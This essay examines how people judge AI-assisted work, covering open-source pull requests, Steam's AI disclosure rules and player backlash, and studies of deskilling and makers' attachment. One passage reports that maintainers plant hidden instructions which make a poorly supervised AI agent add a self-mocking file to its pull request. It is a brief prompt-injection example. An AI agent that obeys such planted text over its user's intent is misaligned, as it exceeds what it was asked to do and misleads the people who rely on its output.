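### A maintainer who welcomes AI contributions

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a component for adding a text terminal to apps. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and he is grateful for them. For years people sent him bug reports, and he had to fix the bugs in his spare time. Now they send a fix with the report. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) sees each of these pull requests as proof that a real user ran into a problem and cared enough to do something about it.

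The code often needs work. Before reading it closely, he has two AI systems review it at his own expense. They find design faults that would take him hours to track down. He finishes the fix himself if the author disappears. He gets angry with people who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back its output, but he thinks the answer is to hold contributors responsible for their work rather than ban their tools.

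His experience seems to contradict Neil's, but they may be dealing with different people. Hardly anyone would choose a terminal component to impress a recruiter, so most of those who send him fixes probably use it. A famous project attracts more people who want their name on it. The important thing is therefore whether contributors use the software, because users have a reason to want it to work, even if they didn't write the fix by hand. Lamb reached a similar view, and wrote in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he now plans to give his review time to people who use the software.

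When De Icaza offered a tested fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed that he had used AI, the project rejected the fix under its rules. He warns that such rules punish people who disclose their AI use and encourage others not to mention it. The 14% disclosure rate in the slop study suggests that many contributors already leave it out.

### Reading the default style

People browsing the web can't ask a site's maker to explain it, so they look for clues in its appearance. Royalty and his friends keep a list of signs that AI designed a site, and so do others. He cites a popular post by the web developer Wes Bos, with examples such as a strip of colour down the left side of a box, labels in small, widely spaced capitals, and a set of nested circles beside the word "live". Royalty thinks people look for these details because they make a lack of effort visible again.

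AI tools produce this look when nobody asks for anything else, so it is fairly good evidence that the maker spent little time on the design, although some people chose these styles themselves before AI made them common. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the site. A volunteer who has spent months carefully collecting bus timetables for her town may know nothing about design and gladly accept whatever the AI suggests, just as programmers have long used ready-made designs. A visitor who leaves because of the cream background would miss her work.

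The clues that Ruiz noticed are as easy to evade as a list of design habits, because an AI agent can fill in a form if somebody tells it to. They mainly catch people who haven't thought about who will receive their work. Some maintainers now set traps for these people. Royalty describes hidden instructions that make a badly supervised AI agent add a file to its pull request in which it calls itself "a sad, dumb little AI driver with no real skills". Anyone who read their request before sending it would notice the file and remove it.

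## How have players and developers responded to AI-made games?

Steam, the main online store for PC games, makes developers disclose some uses of AI, so buyers often know whether AI was involved, while employers and software maintainers mostly have to guess about the work they receive. Players also spend their own money and post public reviews, so Steam offers evidence about behaviour that laboratory experiments with labels can't. It is harder to tell why players react as they do, because people object to AI in games for several reasons, most of which have little to do with effort.

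### What developers have to disclose

Valve, the company that runs Steam, introduced its AI disclosure rule in January 2024. Developers fill in Valve's *Content Survey* before releasing a game, and Valve shows much of what they write about AI on the game's store page. An older version of the survey covered anything made with the help of AI tools, including code.

Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure rule in January 2026. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules*, developers must now disclose content that AI generated for the game, its store page or its marketing, and any content that AI generates during play. GosuGamers quotes the revised form, in which Valve says its concern is what players consume, such as artwork, sound, story and translations, and that "efficiency gains" from AI tools are not the focus.

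Developers don't usually have to disclose that they used an AI coding assistant, although *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Valve's wording doesn't exempt all generated code. Developers also don't have to report how long they worked. Someone who generated a whole game in a weekend needs an AI notice, and so does someone who spent four years on a game and used AI for a few background posters. A buyer who takes the notice as a sign of low effort would misjudge the second developer.

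The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that Valve's reviewers check before release whether developers have properly disclosed their AI use. But developers write the disclosures themselves, and a game without one may still contain AI-made work.

GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* found notices of AI use on 1.3% of games released in 2023, 20.1% in 2025 and 41.0% so far in 2026. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) put the share at 49.9% in October 2026. The share kept rising after Valve reduced what developers need to disclose. By November, so many new games were waiting for approval that Valve changed its release rules to clear the backlog, as Dent (2026) reported in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*.

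### Five objections

It helps to ask what a developer would have to change to satisfy each kind of critic.

| Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The game looks careless | More work on the game, with or without AI |
| The developer used AI at all | Making the game without AI |
| AI takes work from artists and programmers | Hiring people to do the work |
| AI companies trained their models on people's work without consent | Using a model trained only on work whose makers agreed |
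| The developer hid the AI use | Telling buyers before they pay |

Only complaints about carelessness are direct evidence that players treat effort as a sign of care. A player who objects for another reason could believe that a developer cared deeply about a game and still refuse to buy it.

### A game that looked careless

ALIVE Inc used AI for the voices and cutscenes (short films that tell the story) in *Vapor World: Over the Mind*, a Soulslike, or demanding action game in the style of *Dark Souls*. More than 100,000 people had added the game to their Steam wishlists before it went on sale, unfinished, on 18 August 2026. A day later, only 25% of its user reviews were positive, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*.

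The studio had disclosed its use of AI on the store page and said that its team reviewed all the AI-assisted content. One reviewer still complained that the AI was so obvious that it ruined the experience, and that it was "not even subtle". The director, Young Kim, conceded that players who saw a lack of effort were making "a fair reading of what is on screen".

This is the best evidence among the recent cases that players hold missing effort against a game, but Kim's explanation complicates it. He said he chose AI because he believed it could achieve a level of expression beyond the studio's own resources, and because it would let the team concentrate on the rest of the game. If so, the team put its effort into the parts that players control. Players correctly saw that effort was missing from the cutscenes, but they may have misjudged how much the team cared, just as a visitor can misjudge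 the maker of a timetable website with a default AI design.

The 25% figure also needs some caution because it comes from the first day of an unfinished game, which may have had other faults. The reviewer's complaint could also be about AI itself as much as about poor work. A better test would compare the game's cutscenes with equally clumsy ones drawn by hand. Players might have disliked those too, but forgiven a small team that had plainly tried.

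### Ten lines of code in *Big Walk*

In August 2026, House House, the Australian studio behind *Untitled Goose Game*, released *Big Walk*, a game in which friends explore an island and solve puzzles. *How Big Walk inspired a new wave of debate on genAI* (Marshall, 2026) calls it a contender for game of the year. On 10 November, House House confirmed that it had used chatbots while fixing bugs. GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reports that refunds and negative reviews followed, although House House estimated that AI was involved in "well under 0.1%" of the code and said it had not used AI for anything else.

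The studio gave one detailed example. The game ran 50% slower for about 20 seconds around sunrise and sunset because Unity, the software it is built on, was drawing shadows from distant objects that it should have skipped. Unity measured distance along the direction the camera was pointing, so objects far behind the player still cast shadows. The developers read through Unity's code, consulted one of its engineers and tried several approaches that failed. A chatbot then suggested an approach that worked after they substantially rewrote it. The final fix was about ten lines of code.

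It would be hard to call this careless, because the developers went to a lot of trouble, including using the chatbot, over a slowdown that many players might barely have noticed. People had been playing and praising the game for three months, and it hadn't changed when the negative reviews arrived, so the most likely cause is the news about AI. This makes *Big Walk* a cleaner test of how that news affects players than any comparison between different games, but it tests whether they object to AI rather than whether they treat effort as a sign of care.

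Some critics may also have felt misled. House House had disclosed its AI use to the Independent Games Festival, which gives awards to small studios' games, but not on Steam, because it understood that Valve doesn't ask about code or chatbots. Many people don't know the rule is that narrow. Even GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics* describes Steam as requiring a label if AI was involved. The same article reports that the game's reviews were recovering two days after the disclosure, so the backlash may have been more a brief protest than a lasting change in players' opinion of the game.

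Concealment mattered more in an earlier case. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. According to Indie-Games.eu's *The Indie Game Awards Strip Clair Obscur*, the organisers had no complaint about the game's quality but said they had learned of its AI use only after the voting.

### A hit, a replacement and an experiment

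Wen's *It might be impossible to develop a game* (2026) reports that *Slotbound*, made by a solo developer called Optima Arch with generative AI tools, grossed more than $1 million in its first week on Steam. Evidently many people will pay for an AI-made game, which fits Abel and Johnson's finding that readers rated an AI-labelled story lower but gave up just as much money for its ending. We can't tell from sales whether the buyers saw care in *Slotbound*, disliked its use of AI but bought it anyway, or never read the AI notice.

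*Slotbound* is famous partly because it is unusual. In July, GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* described an analysis that attributed 60–90% of the growth in monthly releases to games using AI and found that "almost none of them make money". This doesn't show that AI caused them to fail, since many games made without AI also earn very little.

The detective game *The Roottrees Are Dead* originally used pictures from Midjourney, an AI image generator. The remaster sold on Steam replaced them with human-made art, though the AI pictures still served as a reference. Robin Ward, who co-developed the remaster, accepts that it would count as an AI game under the strictest standards.

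Replacing the AI art addresses the objections of players who dislike how it looks or want a person to have done the work, but not of those who object to using AI at any stage or to how Midjourney was trained. Redoing the art is a visible sign of extra effort, but players can't tell from the pictures alone whether a developer did it to improve the game or to avoid a backlash. It is still reasonable to give the developers some credit for care, because leaving the old pictures in would have been much easier.

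In September, the Japanese studio MAGES announced *Juggernaut*, a 1990s-style shooting game in which AI generated all the code and 60% of the graphics. People criticized the game before they could buy it. Amber V (2026), in *Dev team behind studio MAGES's heavily AI-generated game*, reports that the team found criticism from all over the world "quite mentally draining". The team explained that it was a small research group set up to try kinds of games that MAGES had never made, and that only one of its three projects uses generative AI. Critics had seen some of the graphics but couldn't yet know how well the game played, so they must have been objecting at least partly to the use of AI, or to a respected studio using so much of it.

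### Refusing to vote, and refusing to use it

The *Big Walk* dispute began on 9 November, when 19 of the festival's jurors said they would not vote for any game that used generative AI in any capacity. They had seen many more entries made with it. In their statement, which Plunkett (2026) reprinted in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game'*, they said that generative AI harms the environment, the livelihoods of developers and artists, and the minds of people who use it, and that it reduces the reliability of public information and the power of creative workers.

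None of these is a complaint that AI-made games look careless. The jurors wrote that the harms don't depend on what someone generates, so their position would rule out a game its makers had worked on carefully for ten years if they had asked a chatbot for even a few lines of it. One of the jurors, Osama Dorias, told Wen it was unfair to single out House House, because other developers had also disclosed AI use to the festival but not on Steam. He stands by the pledge and compares it to a juror marking a game down for its huge team or questionable funding.

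The jurors don't speak for the festival, and they acknowledged that other jurors disagreed. But Popular AI notes that panels of roughly seven to ten people choose the finalists in each category, so a few withheld votes could keep a game out.

Trade unions have been similarly strict. The game workers' branch of the IWGB, a British union, joined other European unions in publishing a manifesto against generative AI at any stage of development, including early concept art and reference pictures that players never see. Wen writes that the manifesto also highlights worse working conditions where companies force employees to use AI, and quotes its claim that such work is "less desirable, fulfilling, and educational". That claim is about the maker's experience of the job, so its truth doesn't depend on whether players can tell that AI was used.

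Individual studios give a wider range of reasons for refusing to use generative AI. In Grayson's *All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI* (2026), Aetheric Games argues that users can't verify whether AI companies obtained their training material legally or treated their workers fairly, so they should assume the worst. À La Mode Games says it enjoys creating things and finds it easier to work without AI. Some studios also advertise their refusal with a "No Gen AI" seal.

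Abandoned Sheep, the studio behind *Schrodinger's Cat Burglar*, asks why anyone else should be bothered to care about a person's work if that person "can't be bothered to create their art". But the studio's own experience shows how poorly people can judge effort from a picture. Players accused it of using AI for its main promotional image, which an artist had made by hand in 2022. It commissioned another picture from the same artist, and people wrongly claimed that one was AI-made too. The studio got no credit for its effort, which is the problem Royalty describes.

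Some developers also refuse AI to protect their reputation. For GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games*, Austin Wood spoke to about two dozen independent developers who avoid AI. Some saw it as a threat to their reputation, and others as a trap for people in their first jobs, too great a legal risk, or simply impractical. A studio that fears a backlash may avoid AI without caring much about craft, so refusal is imperfect evidence of care. Wood's interviews and Grayson's list don't show how many developers feel this way, since both drew on developers who refuse AI.

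### The case for using AI

Wen quotes an unnamed independent developer who used to spend 80% of their time working out how to build a feature. Now that AI writes the code, they can spend that time deciding why the feature belongs in the game, and see a working version in an afternoon. The developer compares the change to the arrival of freely available game engines, the ready-made software on which most small studios build, but does not want full automation. If the account is accurate, AI has shifted their effort towards the decisions that affect players most, and the resulting game could show more care despite taking fewer hours to make.

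Other defenders think objecting is pointless. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, argues that AI will play a part in nearly all future production, so a label makes no sense in a game store. He also says Steam's rule makes it much harder for developers to succeed. Cliff Bleszinski, the lead designer of the first three *Gears of War* games, responded to the *Big Walk* reviews by saying that many or even all developers already use AI and can't admit it because of such reactions.

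Bleszinski may exaggerate how many developers use AI, but he is probably right that they have an incentive to hide it. House House suffered for telling the festival about ten lines of code, and would have avoided this by hiding even a thousand. Ward thinks a clear rule would have made House House less likely to use a chatbot, because it would have known in advance that doing so ruled out winning the award.

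Most people in the industry still seem to want disclosure. PC Gamer reports that in a survey by the trade publication GamesIndustry.biz, 88.4% of games workers thought Valve should force developers to declare any use of generative AI. Almost half disagreed with Valve's narrower rule, which it had introduced about two months before the survey was published. Many of them may use AI at work themselves, since 52% of developers in a 2025 Game Developers Conference survey said their companies used generative AI tools. Someone can want other people to disclose AI use without opposing it, and a developer who uses none has a commercial reason to want rivals labelled.

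### Why people treat code and art differently

Wen finds that opposition to AI-generated art is widespread among developers, but their attitude to AI-generated code is less clear. Part of the explanation is that players experience art directly but notice code only through what it does. An extra finger or a lifeless voice can suggest that nobody checked the work. Carelessly generated code may crash the game, but if it runs well, players can't tell that little effort went into it. In *Big Walk*, the AI-assisted code made the game run better.

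People also tend to value art as one person's expression and code because it works. Similarly, the earlier research on handmade objects found that a maker's hand mattered more for a sculpture than for furniture. Steam's rule makes roughly the same distinction, because Valve asks about what players consume.

The IGF jurors reject this distinction. They call programming a creative discipline whose labour deserves the same respect, and they point out that AI companies trained their models on programmers' past work without consent. They are right that the distinction fails for the objections about jobs and consent, because a programmer can lose a job to AI as easily as an illustrator can, and using someone's code without permission is no fairer than using their drawings. The distinction makes much more sense if the question is what players can learn about a maker's care from the finished game.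 Even then it doesn't fully hold, because code determines how a jump feels or how quickly an enemy reacts, and getting those details right takes a great deal of judgement.

### Reviews and sales

Several analyses in 2026 generally found that games that disclose AI use do worse than games that don't. In *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり*, Kano (2026) describes a Japanese-language report of lower sales for disclosed games and asks whether disclosure is the cause or whether many of these games would have failed anyway. The sales figures are estimates based on the number of reviews, so they will be wrong for disclosed games if an AI notice changes how often buyers write reviews.

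The larger difficulty is that the developers who disclose AI use differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 experienced developers and 1,000 beginners each release a game. The experienced developers' games average 80% positive reviews and the beginners' 65%, whether or not they use AI. If 20% of the experienced developers and 60% of the beginners disclose AI, the disclosed games will average about 69% and the others 75%. That is a gap of about six points, even though no player marked a game down for using AI.

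The 2026 paper *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* found that reviews of games that disclosed AI use were 11.9 points less positive than those of a comparison group, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But the comparison games were unusually well liked. Half had at least 97.8% positive reviews, and none had less than 80%. The researchers therefore warn against treating the gap as an effect of disclosure or of quality.

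A study by Game Oracle partly separates established studios from amateurs. *A new study attempts to prove gamers aren't sold on AI* (Hunt, 2026) reports that established studios saw serious declines when they used AI, while amateurs might still make some quick money. Beginners' inexperience can't explain why established studios did worse with AI. One possible reason is that players expect more effort from a studio that has the money for it. But a studio may also turn to AI because it is already short of money or time, and its game might have disappointed people even without AI. PC Games' *Nicht nur bei Slop* (2026), published the day before Hunt's article, reports that the AI notice hurts a game's reviews whatever the developer used AI for. The two articles may describe the same analysis, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

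Undisclosed AI use makes all these comparisons less reliable. Some games in the "no AI" group contain AI-made work that nobody has noticed, perhaps because the developer took more care with it. Games with obvious AI use may therefore be overrepresented in the disclosed group, which would make AI look worse for players than it is.

Written reviews are better evidence of players' reasons than scores are. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclosed using it. AI is therefore one of the things unhappy players complain about, though some may mention it only because the disclosure drew their attention to it.

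Another study of Steam reviews, *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), suggests that players compare the notice with what they can see. For example, developers who disclosed AI for the sound got no credit for honesty if players also spotted AI faults in the pictures. The researchers want Steam to make developers specify which parts AI generated, why they used it, and what people did to the results. Describing the human work would tell buyers something about effort, which the present notice doesn't, but they would still have to take the developer's word for it.

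## Do makers lose skill or attachment when AI does the making?

The European game unions complain that AI work is less fulfilling and less educational. They are claiming that makers who use AI learn less, or forget what they knew, and that they feel less attached to what they make. Researchers have tested the claim about learning fairly well in programming and education, but hardly at all in drawing or design. Most of the evidence about attachment comes from people's memories of things they made.

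### Planning without execution

The best-known theory of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers take the planning of work away from the people who do it. A craftsman decides how to make a chair and then makes it, but in a reorganised workshop an engineer decides and each worker repeats a step that anyone could learn in a morning. *Defending Marx and Braverman* explains that he thought the same was happening in offices. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* says he appealed to a sense that work looked safer, cleaner and more automated but was really less skilled and more closely controlled.

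The standard reply is that new tools also create skills. Braverman would have accepted part of this. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily forces workers into more menial jobs.

Job adverts give the reply some support. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied 14 million adverts from Chinese listed companies between 2018 and 2022 and found that adopting AI led companies to ask for a wider range of skills. Some of these skills were not in the 2018 occupational standards but were added in the 2022 update. But nearly all the adverts came out before ChatGPT, and a longer list of requirements doesn't prove that a job takes more skill. The researchers think AI helped companies describe existing jobs more precisely.

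Generative AI also changes which part of the work people give up. Braverman's worker still carried out the work but no longer planned it. Someone who asks an AI model for a logo gives up the execution instead. An employee could lose both planning and execution. If a manager prompts an image generator and sends the results to an illustrator to fix the hands, the illustrator has no more say in the design than Morris's machine-tender had. Braverman's theory therefore fits AI best when someone other than the worker writes the prompts.

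### Skills that fade, never form or stop paying

People use "deskilling" for three different problems, which need different evidence and different remedies. An illustrator who stops drawing may get worse at it. A student who has always used an image generator may never learn to draw. Another illustrator may draw as well as ever but find nobody who will pay her to do it.

The clearest sign of a skill fading comes from medicine. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, describes a study of doctors who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study covered 1,443 examinations, but it wasn't an experiment, so something else may have changed at the same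 time. The AI also highlighted growths on a screen, which is very different from writing or drawing.

Riva and colleagues use the term "never-skilling", which comes from research on medical education, to mean failing to acquire a basic ability during training. It's easy to miss, because a beginner who has always worked with AI has no earlier performance to compare with. To detect it, researchers have to test beginners who use AI and similar beginners who don't, with both groups working without AI, and compare the results.

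A skill can lose its market value even if nobody gets worse at it. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found a significant drop in freelance job posts for writing and image creation after ChatGPT and image generators came out. Over time, this could also lead to a loss of skill, because illustrators with less paid work get less practice, and beginners who can't get small commissions lose a common way of learning the trade.

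### Programmers learning a new library

The most detailed experiment on skill formation concerns programming. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

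The programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on average, while the others scored 67%. The difference, about 0.74 standard deviations, is fairly large for a single short session. AI users weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors. The typical programmer in that group hit three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the errors involved concepts specific to Trio. Fixing those errors seems to have been a large part of how they learned.

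How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
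| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The last three groups learned about as much as the programmers without AI, who took 23 minutes on average. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Someone who asks good questions about concepts may have been quicker to learn in the first place.

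Some participants pasted the AI's code into their program and others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups did about equally well on the quiz. Effort apparently helped people learn only when it involved working something out.

The experiment measured only about an hour of learning, with a quiz that didn't ask anyone to write code, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The assistant was a chatbot, whereas many programmers now use agents that write and test whole programs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less understanding. Since Trio was new to everyone, the result is about failing to learn a skill and can't show whether experienced programmers lose the skills they already have.

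### Writers after the AI is gone

Trials in other subjects show that the outcome depends heavily on how people use the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Riva and colleagues note that the effect was strongest among people who had asked for answers rather than hints. They also describe a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised marks in maths practice by 48% but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without AI. A version of the tutor that gave hints avoided most of that loss.

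Some results on writing are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same subject without AI or notes. Students who had been allowed AI the first time wrote second essays that graders rated 0.24 standard deviations higher, and they scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a knowledge test.

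Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things or worked on the essay with it. Only 9% mainly had it write for them. Their first essays were rated higher than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. That group probably had only about seven people, so the pattern is only suggestive. The second essays may also have been better because the students knew more about gene editing, rather than because they had become better writers, but clarity and style were among the things that improved most.

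Other studies found no lasting benefit. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. Riva and colleagues describe a trial with 117 university students in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no significant difference to what the students learned. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) found that students who wrote well with AI support also wrote well straight after losing it, but they may have been better writers all along.

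A three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers comes closest to testing professional writers over a meaningful period. David Autor and his colleagues randomly gave some of the lawyers an AI assistant for drafting patents. At the end, all the lawyers marked up a draft without using AI. According to the newsletter The Signal, those who had used AI during the trial did 0.32 standard deviations better, and the benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, who did 0.45 standard deviations better. Junior lawyers did no better on average, though more of them did well and more did badly.

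The senior lawyers seem to have improved, which is good evidence against the idea that experienced writers quickly lose their skill when they use AI. However, according to Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI came with training in how to use it for patent drafting, which may account for some of the gain. Three months may also be too short for skill built over twenty years to fade. The result for juniors fits the worry that people need a foundation of skill before they can learn much from the AI's suggestions.

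### Little evidence from illustration and design

No published trial appears to have given illustrators or designers AI for some months, then taken it away and tested how well they draw or design. Evidence on fiction is almost as scarce. The two experiments on creative writing in Riva and colleagues' table of major studies both measured the work at the end of the task, and neither later tested how well people wrote without AI. Anyone who says that image generators are or aren't destroying artists' skills is extrapolating from programmers, students and lawyers.

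*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) gives a plausible reason to worry that AI could weaken designers' skills. People often get good ideas after putting a problem aside for a while, and designers may lose that pause, along with practice in framing the problem, if AI produces a design in seconds. The paper argues that this is a risk but does not measure designers' skills.

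Observations of experienced people at work are more reassuring. In *Understanding Creative Design Practices among Data Artists* (2026), seven participants designing visual art based on data used AI to build prototypes, explore the data and test directions they were unsure about. One also set it up to play devil's advocate. The researchers concluded that AI made ideas easier to check without replacing the artists' judgement. But these artists had already developed their judgement, and the researchers didn't test how well they worked without AI afterwards.

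*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is slow to gather. Companies' records show millions of people using skills they already have, but don't show whether anyone is learning new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. According to the paper, current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

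### How makers feel about work they made with AI

Makers can keep their skills and still feel that a piece of work isn't really theirs. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg investigated this in three studies with 651 people in the United States and Britain who used AI at least twice a week. Each person thought of one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then answered questions about both.

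In the second study, Carson and colleagues asked 250 people in Britain how much love, effort and quality each work contained, and how authentic, or like themselves, they had felt while making it.

| Average rating out of 7 | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Felt authenticity | 6.21 | 4.97 |

People thought their AI-assisted work was only slightly worse, but felt much less love in it. In the mediation analysis, differences in love accounted for 0.51 points of the 1.25-point gap in authenticity, and differences in effort accounted for 0.16. The five factors the researchers considered left about 0.50 points unexplained. This suggests that makers miss something besides the hours of work. But it can't show that a lack of love made them feel less authentic, because people who felt like impostors might have been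 reluctant to say they loved the result.

Effort seemed to matter more for motivation. People said they were less motivated by enjoyment, learning and self-expression when they used AI, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for effort. Perhaps some of the pleasure of making things comes from the work itself and is lost when AI does that work.

The third study, with 200 Americans, tried to change love directly. After people had chosen the work they made alone, the researchers asked half of them to describe the parts they had felt passionate about and the other half to describe the parts they hadn't. Love ratings were 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, a difference small enough to be chance, and authenticity ratings were almost the same. Carson and colleagues suggest that love for one's own work may be hard to change once it's there. That may be so, but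 the causal claim remains untested because the study didn't clearly change love. The study did again find lower love ratings for AI-assisted work and a link between love and authenticity.

A more basic problem is that people chose which works to recall, and had already chosen when to use AI. Someone might write her wedding speech without AI and use AI for the company newsletter. She would love the speech more whichever way she had written it. The kinds of work also differed. In the second study, 59 people picked a craft or hobby project as the work they had made alone, while 25 picked one as the work they had made with AI. The gap in love ratings was also larger when people recalled the work they had made alone before the work they had made with AI.

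Carson and colleagues avoided assigning people to make something with or without AI because they doubted that anyone would put much love into a task set by a researcher. Their concern is fair, but experiments that did assign people had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed the essay task 11% more when they could use AI. Shen and Tamkin's programmers reported high enjoyment both with and without AI, though some of those with AI said afterwards that they had been lazy. Carson and colleagues cite another study in which people who used AI lost more motivation and became more bored than people who relied on themselves. AI may make chores more pleasant but make work that people would have chosen to do anyway less rewarding.

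A survey of design students at the Politecnico di Milano also suggests that people can stay attached to their work by choosing what to hand over to AI. In *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), only 31% reported losing ownership or creative agency when they used AI. They used it least often for tasks such as making images and prototypes, and they said they systematically corrected and improved what it wrote. They may have kept the parts they cared about most for themselves.

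Love in these studies means a warm passion for the work or for making it, which isn't quite the same as care. A charity worker may feel no attachment to an AI-written leaflet about heating grants and still check every line because its readers need help heating their homes.

### More time for design

Some makers feel closer to their work because of AI. The independent game developer who used to spend 80% of their time on implementation also told Wen that AI lets them work as they once did on large teams at a big studio, "focusing entirely on my discipline". At the studio, though, they had to write specifications to persuade engineers and producers to build a feature, then wait weeks to see it.

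This is a serious objection to the unions' claim that work without AI is more fulfilling. Large studios already separated planning from execution, so this developer was used to designing features that other people built. Working alone meant also doing the engineering, which they may never have enjoyed or thought of as their craft. Wen adds that the unions' claim is debatable for developers with less privilege and fewer resources. Without AI, these developers may not be able to build a feature at all.

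Someone who loves programming for its own sake could have the opposite experience with the same tool. Attachment probably depends on whether AI takes over the part of the job that drew a person to it. Carson and colleagues cite a finding that experts lose more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices do when they use AI, possibly because experts' identity is tied to the skills it replaces.

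The developer's account can't settle whether AI causes deskilling, because the developer learned to design games before AI could build them. A beginner who starts with AI gets the same extra time, but may not know what to do with it.

### Can people learn taste without practice?

One hopeful view is that if machines do the making, the new craft will be taste (knowing what is good) and direction (getting the machine to produce it). Pye's definition of craft allows for this, as long as the result depends on the maker's judgement throughout. But most people who now direct AI well learned their judgement by doing the work themselves. Jarred Sumner, for example, spent a year writing Bun by hand before he directed dozens of copies of an AI model to rewrite it.

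Eisenmann and colleagues tested whether artistic training helps people direct an image generator. They compared 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years in visual art, to 49 other people with similar levels of education. Everyone saw a picture and had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words. In one task they tried to reproduce the picture, and in the other to make something as different from it as possible. A computer model measured how similar the pictures were.

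The artists did better at both tasks, even after the researchers allowed for the artists' greater experience with AI, but the differences were small. Being an artist explained about 3% of the variation in how well people copied and about 1% in how far they diverged. When GPT-4o, an AI model, wrote its own prompts, it roughly matched the artists at copying and did slightly better on average at making something different. So AI can also do some of the directing, at least in a task this narrow.

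People also chose the best of four pictures that the generator made from their prompt, which is closer to a test of taste. Artists were no better at this than anyone else. But the four pictures were usually very similar, so we can learn almost nothing from this result about whether artists have better taste.

Earlier research on drawing gives a stronger reason to think that practice improves visual skill. Eisenmann and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Kozbelt, in which art students did better than other students on visual tasks that involved no drawing. Kozbelt argued that they had learned to analyse what they saw from long experience planning and making pictures. But people who are already good at such tasks may be more likely to go to art school.

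The trials in other fields are consistent with Kozbelt's explanation but don't prove it. Programmers who had to fix their own mistakes were better at finding faults afterwards, and senior lawyers kept more of the benefit of AI than juniors did. But programmers who typed out the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it, so at least some of the work of execution can be removed without reducing what people learn.

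People can also learn from good examples. Riva and colleagues describe a company that trained an AI assistant on its best staff's conversations, then gave it to 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents kept part of their productivity gains when the system went down, so they had probably learned some of what the best staff did. Many good editors have never written a novel, but they have spent years suggesting changes to manuscripts and seeing whether the changes worked.

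Taste probably includes at least two abilities that people learn differently. People can learn to tell which of two posters is better by looking at thousands of posters. Learning why the weaker one fails, and what to change, seems to require trying changes and seeing them go wrong. AI could give a beginner far more of that practice than working by hand, because each attempt takes seconds, but only if she decides for herself what is wrong before she asks for another version. If she just keeps asking until she likes something, she may get a good poster without learning how to improve one herself.

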